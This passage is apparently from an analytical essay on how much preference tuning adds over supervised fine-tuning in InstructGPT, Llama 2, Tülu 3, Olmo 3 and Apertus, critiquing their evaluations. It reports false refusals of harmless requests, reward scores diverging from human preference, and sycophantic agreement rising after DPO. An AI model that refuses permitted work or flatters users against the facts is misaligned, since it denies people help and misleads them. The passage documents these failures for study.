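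To run a similar check on the reward model, the team divided the training raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested how well these predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out and 72.4% for raters in the training data. Since two raters agreed only about 73% of the time, the reward model predicted a new rater's choices nearly as well as another rater could have.

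So InstructGPT's advantage did not come only from fitting the preferences of 40 individuals. The two groups of raters may still have had similar preferences, because they were recruited through the same companies and followed OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final test. This change probably lowered the scores of models trained on the earlier labels. Contractors also wrote the SFT demonstrations under the earlier priorities, however, so it is hard to say whether InstructGPT or the SFT model lost more.

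### Toxicity and truthfulness

RealToxicityPrompts is a dataset of sentence openings, some of them offensive, for a model to complete. Raters judged how three 175B models completed 1,729 of these openings. The SFT model's completions were the least toxic, but raters found them the least natural continuations and liked them least overall. Ouyang and colleagues suggest the SFT model may have written very short or broken text.

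The demonstrations make this plausible, since half of those for contractors' prompts were 18 tokens or shorter. A model that has learned to write very little has few opportunities to offend or please readers.

An automatic toxicity score, on which lower is better, gives a more detailed picture for the 175B models.

| Instruction before the sentence | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
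| Be polite and respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the instruction asked for respectful text, and in that case the SFT model did just as well. When the instruction asked for offensive text, InstructGPT was by far the most toxic of the three. Preference tuning seems mainly to have made the model more likely to follow instructions, as one would expect from training that prioritized helpfulness.

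The paper also reports results on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness whose questions invite popular misconceptions. An automatic grader rated 25% of the 175B GPT-3's answers both truthful and informative, compared with 27% for the SFT model and 69% for InstructGPT. Nearly all of this measured gain came from preference tuning, but the grader exaggerated the gains of the PPO models, according to two of the test's creators who are thanked in the paper's acknowledgements. Human graders found a significant but small improvement over GPT-3, and they rated the 1.3B InstructGPT model slightly below GPT-3 of the same size.

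### The "alignment tax"

Preference tuning also made the models worse at some tasks. The table shows how the 175B models scored on four public benchmarks when the prompt included worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT (PPO with pretraining text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
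| Translation from French | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending), % | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

OpenAI called these losses an "alignment tax" and feared that developers would avoid a training method that made their models less capable. SFT caused part of the loss, lowering scores by about five points in translation and on HellaSwag. PPO then lowered them by another 14 points on SQuADv2 and more than 8 in translation.

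The remedy was to keep training on ordinary text during PPO. For each passage $z$ from GPT-3's own pretraining data, the team added a term to the PPO objective:

$$\gamma \log \pi(z)$$

This rewards the model for still predicting such text well. Training used a $\gamma$ of 27.8 and eight passages for every answer the model wrote during PPO. When tested with worked examples in the prompt, the resulting model regained the lost SQuADv2 score, recovered most of the loss in translation, and scored above GPT-3 on HellaSwag.

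The recovery was less complete without worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the SFT model 15.8 and InstructGPT 15.2, so nearly all of the loss occurred before training on preference judgements began.

As an alternative, the team tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3B model. Even at 100 times the usual strength, the penalty did not restore the lost scores, and it sharply reduced the reward. A likely reason is that PPO computes the penalty only on answers to customers' prompts, so it does not directly protect the model's behaviour on other kinds of text, such as a French sentence to be translated.

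### What else differed between the two models

The team started InstructGPT's PPO training from a separate SFT model, trained with two passes over the demonstrations instead of the 16 used for the SFT model it was tested against, and with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The comparison therefore does not quite isolate the effect of adding preference tuning to the same SFT model, and the two models also differed in several other ways.

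| | SFT baseline | InstructGPT | Which model it probably helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over the demonstrations | 16 | 2, then PPO | SFT |
| Basis for choosing the final version | Reward-model score | Human ratings | InstructGPT |
| Customer prompts with human labels | 1,430 | The same, plus 26,584 | InstructGPT |
| Pretraining text | None | In both stages | InstructGPT, slightly |
| Reward model used in training | None | 6B at every size | InstructGPT at 1.3B |
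| Compute at 175B, in petaflop/s-days | 4.9 | 60 | InstructGPT, slightly |

After the first of their 16 passes, the SFT models became worse at predicting demonstrations they had not seen, but further passes still improved their reward-model scores and human ratings. The baseline was therefore probably better than the model PPO started from, so PPO may have improved on its starting model by more than the 73% suggests. However, Ouyang and colleagues found that PPO's results did not depend much on which SFT model it began with.

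The choice of checkpoint, by contrast, favored the PPO models. The team selected the SFT baseline using reward-model scores, which track human ratings only roughly. For PPO, the team tried several learning rates, which control the size of each training step, and kept the models that people rated highest. At 175B they could try only two learning rates, so PPO's advantage from this selection was small.

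The source of the prompts looks like the most serious problem. The final test used customers' prompts, but the SFT model had seen demonstrations for only 1,430 customer prompts, while the reward model had learned from rankings on almost 19 times as many. The contractors' prompts were also less varied than their number suggests, because many repeated an instruction with a different set of examples. The demonstrations were short too. Even for customers' prompts, half were 39 tokens or fewer, although customers mostly wanted pieces of writing.

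In the serendipity example, the contractor's demonstration is one 14-word sentence, while InstructGPT's answer has 55 words. If InstructGPT generally wrote longer answers than the SFT model, and raters preferred them for their length, some of its lead would be due to length. Ouyang and colleagues did not correct their win rates for length, though they told raters to mark down overly long or rambling answers.

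The 6B reward model and 6B value model used in training helped the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3B parameters, the most. Its strong results against the 175B SFT model therefore depended partly on these larger networks. They aren't needed after training, so a developer who wants a model that is cheap to run may fairly count their use as an advantage of the method. A 6B reward model might have limited the 175B InstructGPT model, but in preliminary experiments, 6B reward models produced PPO models as good as those trained with larger reward models.

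The 175B InstructGPT model took about 12 times as much compute to train as the SFT model, but this difference matters less to the comparison than it may appear. Some of the extra compute came from mixing in pretraining text, which roughly doubles the training time and barely affected the ratings. The team had also tuned the number of passes over the demonstrations for SFT, so more training on the same demonstrations would probably not have improved the baseline, though new demonstrations might have.

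### Was it worth a hundredfold increase in size?

In their discussion, Ouyang and colleagues claim that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a 100-fold increase in size would, with a small fraction of the compute. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while SFT and PPO for the 175B model together took about 65, or 1.8% as much.

Davidson and colleagues offer a way to test the claim. They define the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement as

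$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

where $C$ is the compute used to pretrain the improved model, and $C'$ is what a model without the improvement would need to perform equally well. All the GPT-3 models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so compute is proportional to size. If a 1.3B model with the improvement beats a 175B model without it, the gain is at least 175/1.3, or roughly 130.

From the graph of win rates, they estimated a more than 130-fold gain from adding a good prompt to GPT-3, a more than 30-fold gain from SFT over the prompted model, and a more than 130-fold gain from RLHF over SFT. Multiplying the last two gives their total of more than 3,900-fold for RLHF over the prompted model. By these estimates, the claim about RLHF holds even against SFT, a stricter comparison than the one in the abstract.

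But the first estimate equates the prompt, which came from a competition in which two people spent an hour each, with a 130-fold increase in pretraining. It seems more likely that increasing the model's size was a poor way to get what the raters wanted. A larger GPT-3 is better at continuing text, but it still isn't trained to answer questions. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high gain may mean only that extra compute does little for the task.

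The 175B models were also weaker than they could have been. According to a rule of thumb that Davidson and colleagues apply elsewhere in their paper, the compute used for GPT-3 would have produced a better model if it had gone into training a smaller one on about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. The estimated gains would probably have been lower against a model trained that way.

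The total of 3,900 deserves little weight. Davidson and colleagues call it overly optimistic, because RLHF trains directly for the ratings that the test measures, and they suspect that gains from several improvements do not multiply. A footnote to the same passage gives a different product, 4 × 130 = 520, which suggests that the estimate for SFT was once 4 rather than 30. They also estimate the compute required at 0.31% of pretraining, well below the 1.8% that follows from OpenAI's figures.

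They add that InstructGPT had a gain equivalent to more than 130 times the model size on three public benchmarks, where a 1.3B model beat the 175B GPT-3. One is TruthfulQA, which has a generous automatic grader. The other two score summaries by their word overlap with a reference, and the InstructGPT paper gives each of its 12 models the same score on both, which looks like a copying error. In the printed scores, the 1.3B SFT model also does slightly better than the 175B GPT-3, and the 175B SFT model does slightly better than InstructGPT.

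For RLHF alone, the claim that it can make up for a hundredfold difference in model size is based on one graph, in which raters preferred the 1.3B model's outputs to those of the 175B supervised model more than half the time. That supervised model had learned from short demonstrations, few of them written for customers' prompts. A fairer comparison would use a 175B model trained on demonstrations for the 26,584 customer prompts for which contractors ranked answers instead of writing them.

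## Llama 2: successive versions and the claim of surpassing human writers

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that anyone could download, together with chat versions that had gone through both SFT and preference tuning. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe the training and suggest that language models can write better than their human annotators because of preference tuning. The data, the reward models and the training method all kept changing over months of development, and the paper contains no experiment that isolates what the preference judgements added. The studies it cites for the claim about human writers mostly tested something other than writing.

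### Fifty-one comparisons for every demonstration

Meta began SFT with public instruction data but found much of it too uniform and too poor in quality for a chat model. It got notably better results by setting aside millions of these examples and using a much smaller number from paid annotators, who wrote both the prompt and the answer. One answer, for example, was a rhyme for remembering the first ten chemical elements. Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations because it found that tens of thousands were enough for a good result.

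For the preference data, annotators wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model, chose the better one and marked how much better it was. They judged helpfulness and safety separately, and the team trained a reward model for each. The 14 weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 and totaled 1,418,091, or about 51 comparisons for every demonstration.

Lambert estimated in the Interconnects newsletter post *Llama 2 follow-up* that Meta paid about $8 million for these comparisons. The demonstrations would have cost as much only at about $290 each, so Meta probably spent far more on comparisons. The Llama 2 paper doesn't show what the same money would have achieved if spent on demonstrations.

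### Five versions, each different in several ways

Touvron and colleagues trained five successive preference-tuned versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Through V4 they used only rejection sampling, scoring the samples with the best reward model available at the time. For V5 they applied PPO after rejection sampling.

Only the 70B model generated these samples. The smaller chat models learned from the answers chosen from them, so any gain the 7B model made over its SFT version combines the effects of preference judgements and of copying a model ten times its size. The team left studying the effect of copying to future work.

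Each round also brought new comparisons and a newer reward model, and the team asked annotators for progressively harder prompts. V3 learned only from V2's samples and became worse at writing rhyming poems, so later versions also learned from the best samples of all earlier rounds. After V3, the team added Ghost Attention, a technique that trains the model to keep following an instruction from the start of a conversation. When the model was tested on a persona or hobby from the first message, its accuracy at the fourth turn was 10% without Ghost Attention and 100% with it. If V4 beat V3, any of these changes could be the reason.

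### ChatGPT as the yardstick

The team plotted how often each SFT and RLHF version beat ChatGPT, on 584 prompts for helpfulness and 1,586 for safety. With Meta's reward models as judges, Llama 2-Chat passed 50% on both measures after V3. With GPT-4 as the judge, its lead was smaller, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. The paper shows the results for individual versions only as points on a graph.

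Lambert wrote in an earlier Interconnects post, *Llama 2*, that PPO added only a small improvement at the end of this curve. If so, most of the improvement after SFT came from fine-tuning on selected answers. Selecting answers seems to have mattered more than the reinforcement-learning algorithm, although PPO came last and may have had less left to improve.

Scores from Meta's reward models are weak evidence of this progress, because the team trained the chat models to produce answers that scored highly and used the scores to choose among candidate models in each round. OpenAI's summarization study had already shown that such scores can keep rising while people like the answers less. To check for this, Touvron and colleagues had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale, and the average ratings rose with the reward scores. They also scored the models with another reward model,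 trained on public preference data, and saw no sign that the original scores had drifted away from human preferences.

A second graph, which shows the distribution of reward scores for successive versions, has the same weakness. From the SFT models to the RLHF models, the whole distribution moves towards higher scores, and the lowest-scoring answers gradually disappear. Meta presents this as evidence that preference tuning removes a model's worst answers. That may well be true, but rejection sampling selects answers by their reward scores, so the graph would look much the same even if readers noticed no improvement.

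### People rated only the finished models

The main human evaluation used about 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each pair of answers. It compared the finished Llama 2-Chat models with other developers' models, including ChatGPT, Google's PaLM, and the open models Falcon, MPT and Vicuna. The other models differ from Llama 2-Chat in both pretraining and later training, so the evaluation cannot show which stage was responsible for a win.

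Against ChatGPT, the 70B model won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Counting each tie as half a win gives about 52%, well below the 60% or more it scored when GPT-4 judged a smaller set of prompts. The result also depended on the system prompt (a block of standing instructions). Meta had given ChatGPT the same one as its own model, and when the team removed it from ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's wins rose from 36% to 44%.

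Neither the main text nor the appendix reports any test in which people compared an SFT version with a preference-tuned one. Meta probably has such numbers. Whenever the team finished a new version, it sampled answers from both the old and the new model for the next batch of annotation, so the annotators' choices also compared the two models. Thomas Scialom, who led this part of the project, said in a 2024 interview with the podcast Latent Space that the team can calculate a win rate from these choices automatically. A win rate for RLHF-V1 against the last SFT version would be close to the add-on comparison that the paper lacks, but Meta did not publish one.

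### What the safety experiments held fixed

The paper comes closest to an ablation in its chapter on safety. Annotators wrote adversarial prompts to provoke unsafe answers, then wrote safe answers to them for SFT. The model quickly learned to answer safely, often in more detail than the average annotator, so after a few thousand of these demonstrations the team switched entirely to safety comparisons.

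To measure the effect of safety RLHF, the team compared two intermediate versions of the chat model. Both had gone through preference tuning, but only one version's tuning had included adversarial prompts. That version scored higher on safety, with far fewer answers near zero, and its helpfulness scores did not noticeably drop. All of these scores came from Meta's reward models. The experiment shows what adversarial prompts add to preference tuning, but not how much safer preference tuning makes an SFT model.

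One example compares an SFT model with the final one. When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, the second SFT version wrote it and RLHF-V5 refused. Five rounds of changes separate these two models, so the example illustrates the progress of the whole project.

In another experiment, Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. They describe this as varying the data in the RLHF stage, but they trained all six models with the SFT recipe, starting from the pretrained model and making two passes over the data. More safety data raised the average safety score considerably and left the average helpfulness score about the same. Touvron and colleagues think the large amount of helpfulness data kept helpfulness from falling.

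The average did not reflect a rise in false refusals, in which the model declines a harmless request because of an irrelevant safety concern. The team trained a classifier to detect them. As the safety data increased, false refusals rose from 1 case (0.006%) to 8 (0.05%) on ordinary helpfulness prompts, and from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous. For example, the fully trained model refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, because it treated "crack" as meaning cocaine.

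Another prompt asked the model to play a woman who considers pineapple on pizza an abomination, and invited her out for a slice. With up to half of the safety data, the model played along. With all of it, the model declined and objected to the word "abomination". The helpfulness score fell from 0.81 to 0.04, while the safety score rose from 0.44 to 0.70.

Interconnects reported that, after the release, users complained of the model refusing to explain how to make spicy mayo or kill a process (stop a running program). These anecdotes don't show how common such refusals were, but they suggest that Meta's helpfulness prompts missed some of the ordinary requests that trigger them. In Meta's experiment, false refusals increased with more safety data under the SFT recipe, so reinforcement learning is not needed to produce them, although many people blamed RLHF.

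The reward used in PPO may have made matters worse. For each answer, it used either the safety score $R_s$ or the helpfulness score $R_h$:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run. The model refuses, and the refusal scores 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. If the prompt is tagged as risky, only the safety score counts. That is sensible here, but a harmless prompt wrongly tagged as risky would also be scored only on safety, and the reward used in PPO would then not directly favor a helpful answer over a safe refusal.

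Meta used human testers to measure safety across versions. Over several months, more than 350 people tried to provoke unsafe answers, and the number of successful prompts against the 7B model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. SFT, preference tuning and new data from the attacks could all have contributed to this fourfold drop.

### As good as the annotators before preference tuning

To check the quality of its demonstrations, the team compared 180 answers written by annotators with answers sampled from the SFT model. The team was surprised to find that the model's answers were often competitive with the handwritten ones, and concluded that it should shift some annotation effort from demonstrations to preference comparisons.

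This is the paper's most direct evidence about how models compare with human writers. The model's answers were already competitive with the annotators' after pretraining and SFT, before any preference tuning.

The evidence is also thin. Touvron and colleagues give no win rate and do not say how they judged an answer competitive or whether the readers knew which answers came from the model. Even a formal test with 180 pairs would have had a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

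Scialom later made a stronger claim in the Latent Space interview. Scialom recalled planning to buy another 100,000 demonstrations until a human evaluation, a few weeks into the project, found that the model's answers were better than the annotators' most of the time. It is unclear whether this was the same check, and Scialom did not specify which version of the model was evaluated. Asked how much of the improvement after pretraining came from preference annotation and how much from supervised annotation, Scialom answered "100% to RLHF", but added that a model needs some SFT before RLHF can start.

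### What the two cited studies measured

In the paper's discussion chapter, Touvron and colleagues posit that language models' superior writing, as seen when they surpass human annotators in certain tasks, is "fundamentally driven by RLHF". They cite two studies of ChatGPT from early 2023.

To posit something is to put it forward without proof, but accounts of the claim have tended to omit this qualification. The summary in Interconnects quotes the claim without the word "posit". The show notes for Jon Krohn's podcast interview with Scialom describe RLHF as moving a model's outputs from the human average to "excellent, often superhuman quality".

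Neither study can support the claim about RLHF. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) tested whether ChatGPT could label texts for political research. They asked it questions about 6,183 tweets and news articles, such as whether a tweet was about content moderation, or whether it supported repealing a particular US law. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, answered the same questions from the same instructions. On average, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

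ChatGPT had to choose labels, so the study did not test writing. The study measured accuracy as agreement with research assistants whom the team had trained, on texts where two of them had chosen the same label. By this measure, ChatGPT could beat the online workers but not the trained assistants. On a question with only two possible answers, its accuracy was 83% for tweets by members of Congress but 59% for a set of tweets from 2023.

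Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT was more consistent than the trained annotators. Two runs of ChatGPT chose the same label 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 79% for two trained annotators and 56% for two online workers. But the two runs came from one model, which can repeat its own mistakes, whereas the human figures compare different people.

Preference tuning does not seem necessary for this kind of success either. According to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023), Alizadeh and colleagues later repeated the comparison with open models such as FLAN, which have no preference tuning. ChatGPT did best, but the open models came close and also beat the online workers.

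The other cited study, *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2023), does include some writing. Huang, Kwak and An gave ChatGPT 795 tweets from a dataset of implicit hate speech, which hints at hatred without stating it. They asked ChatGPT whether each tweet was hateful and had it explain why in one sentence. ChatGPT recognized 80% as hateful. Every tweet in the test was labeled hateful in the dataset, so the figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT would mislabel a harmless tweet as hateful.

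For 100 of the tweets, online workers rated either ChatGPT's explanation or a human-written one on a scale from 1 to 7. ChatGPT's explanations scored higher for clarity (5.39 against 4.68), but the two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in how informative they were. The human texts were short statements of what a tweet implied, such as "non-white people are enemies", while ChatGPT wrote whole sentences giving its reasons. This difference in format may explain some of the gap in clarity.

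Neither study included a version of ChatGPT without preference tuning, so the results would look the same whether its abilities came from pretraining, SFT or RLHF. In OpenAI's summarization study, raters preferred the preference-tuned models' summaries to human ones. That study would have been a better source because it also tested SFT models.

### Does imitation have a ceiling?

Touvron and colleagues also argue for their conjecture without relying on the two studies. A model that imitates annotators learns from their poor answers as well as their good ones, and can never write better than the most skilled of them. But people can recognize a better answer than they could write themselves, so comparisons can teach a model to avoid the poor answers and eventually to write better than the annotators.

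SFT copies poor examples, but developers can remove many of them before training, as Meta did when it discarded millions. Deciding which demonstrations are good also takes human judgement, though it does not require a reward model or training on comparisons.

The ceiling is less certain. Suppose that an answer has five points where a writer can go wrong, and that each annotator gets each point right 90% of the time, independently of the others. An annotator then writes a fully correct answer with probability

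$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly and samples from them is also right 59% of the time. If it always chooses the most probable option instead, it gets all five points right every time and beats every annotator it learned from. This works only if the annotators make different mistakes. If most of them share a misconception, the model will learn it, but raters with the same misconception would also reward answers that contain it.

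A model also has knowledge from pretraining that no single annotator has. This may be why Llama 2's safe answers were more detailed than the average annotator's when the team had collected only a few thousand safety demonstrations. However, Meta did not compare its SFT model with its most skilled annotators, so this does not show that the model surpassed them.

Preference tuning does offer a plausible way past the best writer. Suppose that the SFT model writes an answer better than any annotator's once in 20 attempts. The chance that 20 samples include at least one such answer is

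$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If the reward model can identify that answer, fine-tuning on it makes similar answers more common. Meta's measurements are consistent with this. As the number of samples per prompt increased to 100, the highest reward among them kept rising while the median stayed the same. On this account, though, the SFT model can already surpass its annotators occasionally, and preference tuning makes it do so more reliably.

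The method therefore depends on how well people and reward models can judge answers. Scialom says in Latent Space, for example, that most people struggle to write a good haiku but can easily say which of two they prefer. That seems right for poems, and probably for many other requests. Touvron and colleagues write only that annotators are "arguably" more consistent when they compare answers than when they write them, and they did not measure the difference.

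The Llama 2 data suggest that judging becomes harder as models improve. Over the 14 batches, annotators increasingly rated the better answer as only negligibly better or were unsure. The helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 81% of pairs where one answer was significantly better, but on only 55% where the difference was negligible, barely above chance. In the final human evaluation, agreement among raters ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and was lowest when the two models were similar in quality. A model that already writes as well as its annotators will often produce pairs of answers that are this close in quality.

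The writing itself can also sway readers' judgements. Huang and colleagues took tweets on which ChatGPT disagreed with the dataset's labels and asked online workers whether they were hateful, scoring yes as 1 and no as −1. The average was −0.41 for workers who saw only the tweet, −0.52 for those who also saw ChatGPT's explanation, and +0.29 for those who saw the human-written one. Huang and colleagues warn in their conclusion that ChatGPT could mislead people when it is wrong. If raters are easier to persuade than to inform, they can rate a model's answers above their own even when the model's answers are no better.

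Meta nevertheless took the argument further with Llama 3. According to Scialom, the model's training after pretraining used almost no human-written answers. The team generated the first set of demonstrations with the final version of Llama 2-Chat because they expected human annotators to write worse ones. Llama 3's SFT stage therefore already contained what Llama 2 had learned from preference judgements. A comparison between that SFT model and its preference-tuned successor would measure the value of more preference tuning, but not what the earlier judgements had contributed to both models.

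## Stage-by-stage scores in open training recipes

Meta released the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 but not the SFT versions in between, so outsiders could not run the comparison missing from its paper. Some later projects publish the model after every stage, along with the training data and a table of benchmark scores. In these tables, preference tuning raises chat scores, usually by a lot, and often raises mathematics scores too. Its effect on instruction following and safety varies. Unlike InstructGPT, these projects get most of their labels from other language models, and a further stage of reinforcement learning accounts for some of the gains.

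### Three recipes

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, produced two of the three recipes. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then a method they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing the final number in a mathematics answer with the known solution. The program gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

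In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used the same three stages on base models that the institute had pretrained itself. Olmo 3 has a Think version, which writes out long reasoning before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, October 2026) is the newest of the three and comes from a Swiss project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. It puts reinforcement learning before DPO, so its scores show what preference tuning adds to a model that has already had SFT and reinforcement learning.

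| Recipe | Demonstrations | Preference set | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 939,000 | 271,000 pairs (8B), 334,000 (70B) | Mostly GPT-4o's ratings |
| Olmo 3 Think | 2.3 million | 200,000 pairs | No judge: a strong model's answer always beats a weak one's |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2.2 million | 260,000 pairs | GPT-4.1 for about half, no judge for the rest |
| Apertus 1.5 | 3.7 million, plus images and audio | About 246,000 prompts | Ratings by Qwen models |

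### What changed, skill by skill

The next table shows the change in score, in points, from just before preference tuning to just after it. The preceding stage was reinforcement learning for Apertus and SFT for the others.

| | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | Olmo Instruct 7B | Olmo Instruct 32B | Olmo Think 7B | Apertus 8B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (AlpacaEval) | +21.1 | +23.3 | +21.5 | +27.5 | +6.7 | +12.1 | +33.5 |
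| Mathematics (MATH) | +10.5 | +8.6 | +14.5 | +12.2 | −2.0 | +4.9 | +7.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | +2.8 | +4.4 | +2.0 | +2.9 | −0.1 | +4.1 | +5.2 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | +8.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.4 | −2.0 | +3.8 | −1.0 |
| Safety (average of several tests) | −5.9 | −5.4 | +0.4 | −3.2 | +1.9 | – | – |

AlpacaEval measures how often a language-model judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed opponent. On the ten benchmarks reported for all three sizes of Tülu 3, it accounts for 54% of the total gain from DPO at 8B, 68% at 70B and 89% at 405B. At 405B, the MATH score fell from 63.4 to 59.9 after DPO, before RLVR raised it to 67.3. A two-point improvement in the average after DPO can therefore largely reflect a language-model judge's preference for the new answers.

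Longer answers may be part of the reason. When the Apertus team began preference tuning its 70B model, the average answer on three chat benchmarks grew from 253 to 495 tokens.

The mathematics gains are harder to put down to a judge's taste, since a MATH answer is either right or wrong. They also run against the InstructGPT results, where PPO lowered several benchmark scores. Knowledge scores rose by a few points in most models. (Lambert and colleagues print two MMLU scores for the 8B SFT model, 65.9 and 62.1, so the gain there might be 6.6 points rather than 2.8.)

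IFEval tests whether a model obeys constraints that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The 8B Tülu 3 model gained 8.3 points on it, and the 70B model gained almost nothing. The 8B model had more room to improve, and its preference set also contained 19,890 pairs aimed at this skill, which the 70B set lacked. For each pair, GPT-4o loosened one constraint in a prompt and answered the easier version, and that answer became the rejected response to the original prompt.

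Tülu 3's safety score fell at every size, including from 87.7 to 85.5 at 405B. Apertus improved on ToxiGen, a test of toxicity, by 8.6 points at 8B and 3.0 at 70B. But Xu and colleagues report that refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose sharply during the alignment stages, much as false refusals did in Meta's safety experiment.

### Labels without people

People judged which answers were better for InstructGPT and Llama 2. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues had four models answer each prompt and asked GPT-4o to rate every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. They used the answer with the highest average rating as the preferred answer and a randomly chosen lower-rated one as the rejected answer.

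The choice of judge made little difference. The team had five language models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained a model on each set of labels, and the average scores ranged from 56.6 to 57.3. But all five judges came from the GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 families, so they may favour similar answers. The team also generated new answers and labels for prompts from existing preference sets, including HelpSteer2, which people had labelled. DPO worked better on the new versions. This doesn't show that GPT-4o judges better than people do, because the answers had changed as well as the labels. Ivison and colleagues' comparison of human and synthetic preference sets, covered in the next section, is more direct.

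Olmo 3 Think uses preference pairs chosen without a judge. For every prompt, the preferred answer comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about 50 times smaller. The idea, called delta learning, is that the model being trained learns from the difference between the two answers, so neither has to be especially good.

Ettinger and colleagues tested this in an experiment close to the matched design described at the start. They took one 7B SFT checkpoint and trained it further, either with DPO on preference pairs or with more SFT on the preferred answers alone. The checkpoint averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. DPO raised the average to 72.9, while the extra SFT lowered it to 64.5 and reduced the score on every benchmark.

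The gain required training on the bad answers as well as the good ones. This is limited evidence against SFT in general, because the team suspects that the winning answers were weaker than the demonstrations the model had already learned from. Better demonstrations might have helped. "Learning from preferences" is also an odd name for this method, since the only judgement involved is that a large model usually gives better answers than a tiny one.

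A model trained this way can learn any difference between the two sources. Larger models write longer answers, for instance, so for Instruct the team discarded chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), an outside study of the released checkpoints, found another side effect in Olmo 3 7B. The rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with whatever the user believes) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on the strong-versus-weak pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on the GPT-judged pairs.

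Judged pairs also needed a large gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers. When the Olmo team switched to a newer judge and better models to write the answers, the new preference set did worse than the old one, apparently because nearly all the answers were good. Adding weak models and always rejecting the worst answer fixed this. The Apertus team likewise paired the best and worst answers from 24 models, ranging from 0.5B to 675B parameters, but used these pairs only for its 70B model. For the 8B model it used online DPO, in which the model being trained writes 12 answers to each prompt, a Qwen model scores them for helpfulness, and the best and worst form the pair. Like PPO and unlike standard DPO, this method trains the model on its own fresh samples.

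### PPO against DPO in Tülu 3

Most of the settings that Lambert and colleagues tried for preference tuning made the model worse. In an early trial they began with an SFT checkpoint that averaged 55.7 and ran 11 versions of preference tuning on one public dataset. Eight finished below 55.7, one equalled it and two beat it. Both PPO runs fell short, at 54.5 and 55.5, as did ordinary DPO at 55.2. The best run, at 57.3, used a variant of DPO that corrects for length:

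$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Ordinary DPO adds up the changes over all tokens, so a long answer can build up a large ratio from tiny changes to each token. Dividing by length gives an average per token. These averages are small, so $\beta$ has to be larger. The team used 5, which for a 50-token answer has the same effect as an ordinary $\beta$ of 0.1. Even this variant fell to 46.8 with poorly chosen settings.

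Later the team ran a more careful test, training PPO's reward model on the same preference data used for DPO and using the same prompts for both methods. PPO scored the same as DPO or slightly lower. It took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one, so PPO used 14 times the machine time. DPO therefore made better use of machine time in this test, but the team trained the reward model only once and did not try to improve it, so the result doesn't show the best PPO can do.

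DPO uses little compute, which also eases the earlier concern about extra compute. The final 8B DPO run took 80 GPU-hours and the SFT run before it took 192, whereas InstructGPT's preference tuning used many times the compute of its SFT stage. These figures exclude generating and rating the answers.

### Does reinforcement learning make the preference stage redundant?

The gain from SFT to DPO overstates what preference tuning contributes to the finished model if a later stage would have produced the same improvement without it. Ettinger and colleagues tested this for Olmo 3 Think 7B by running reinforcement learning with and without a DPO stage first.

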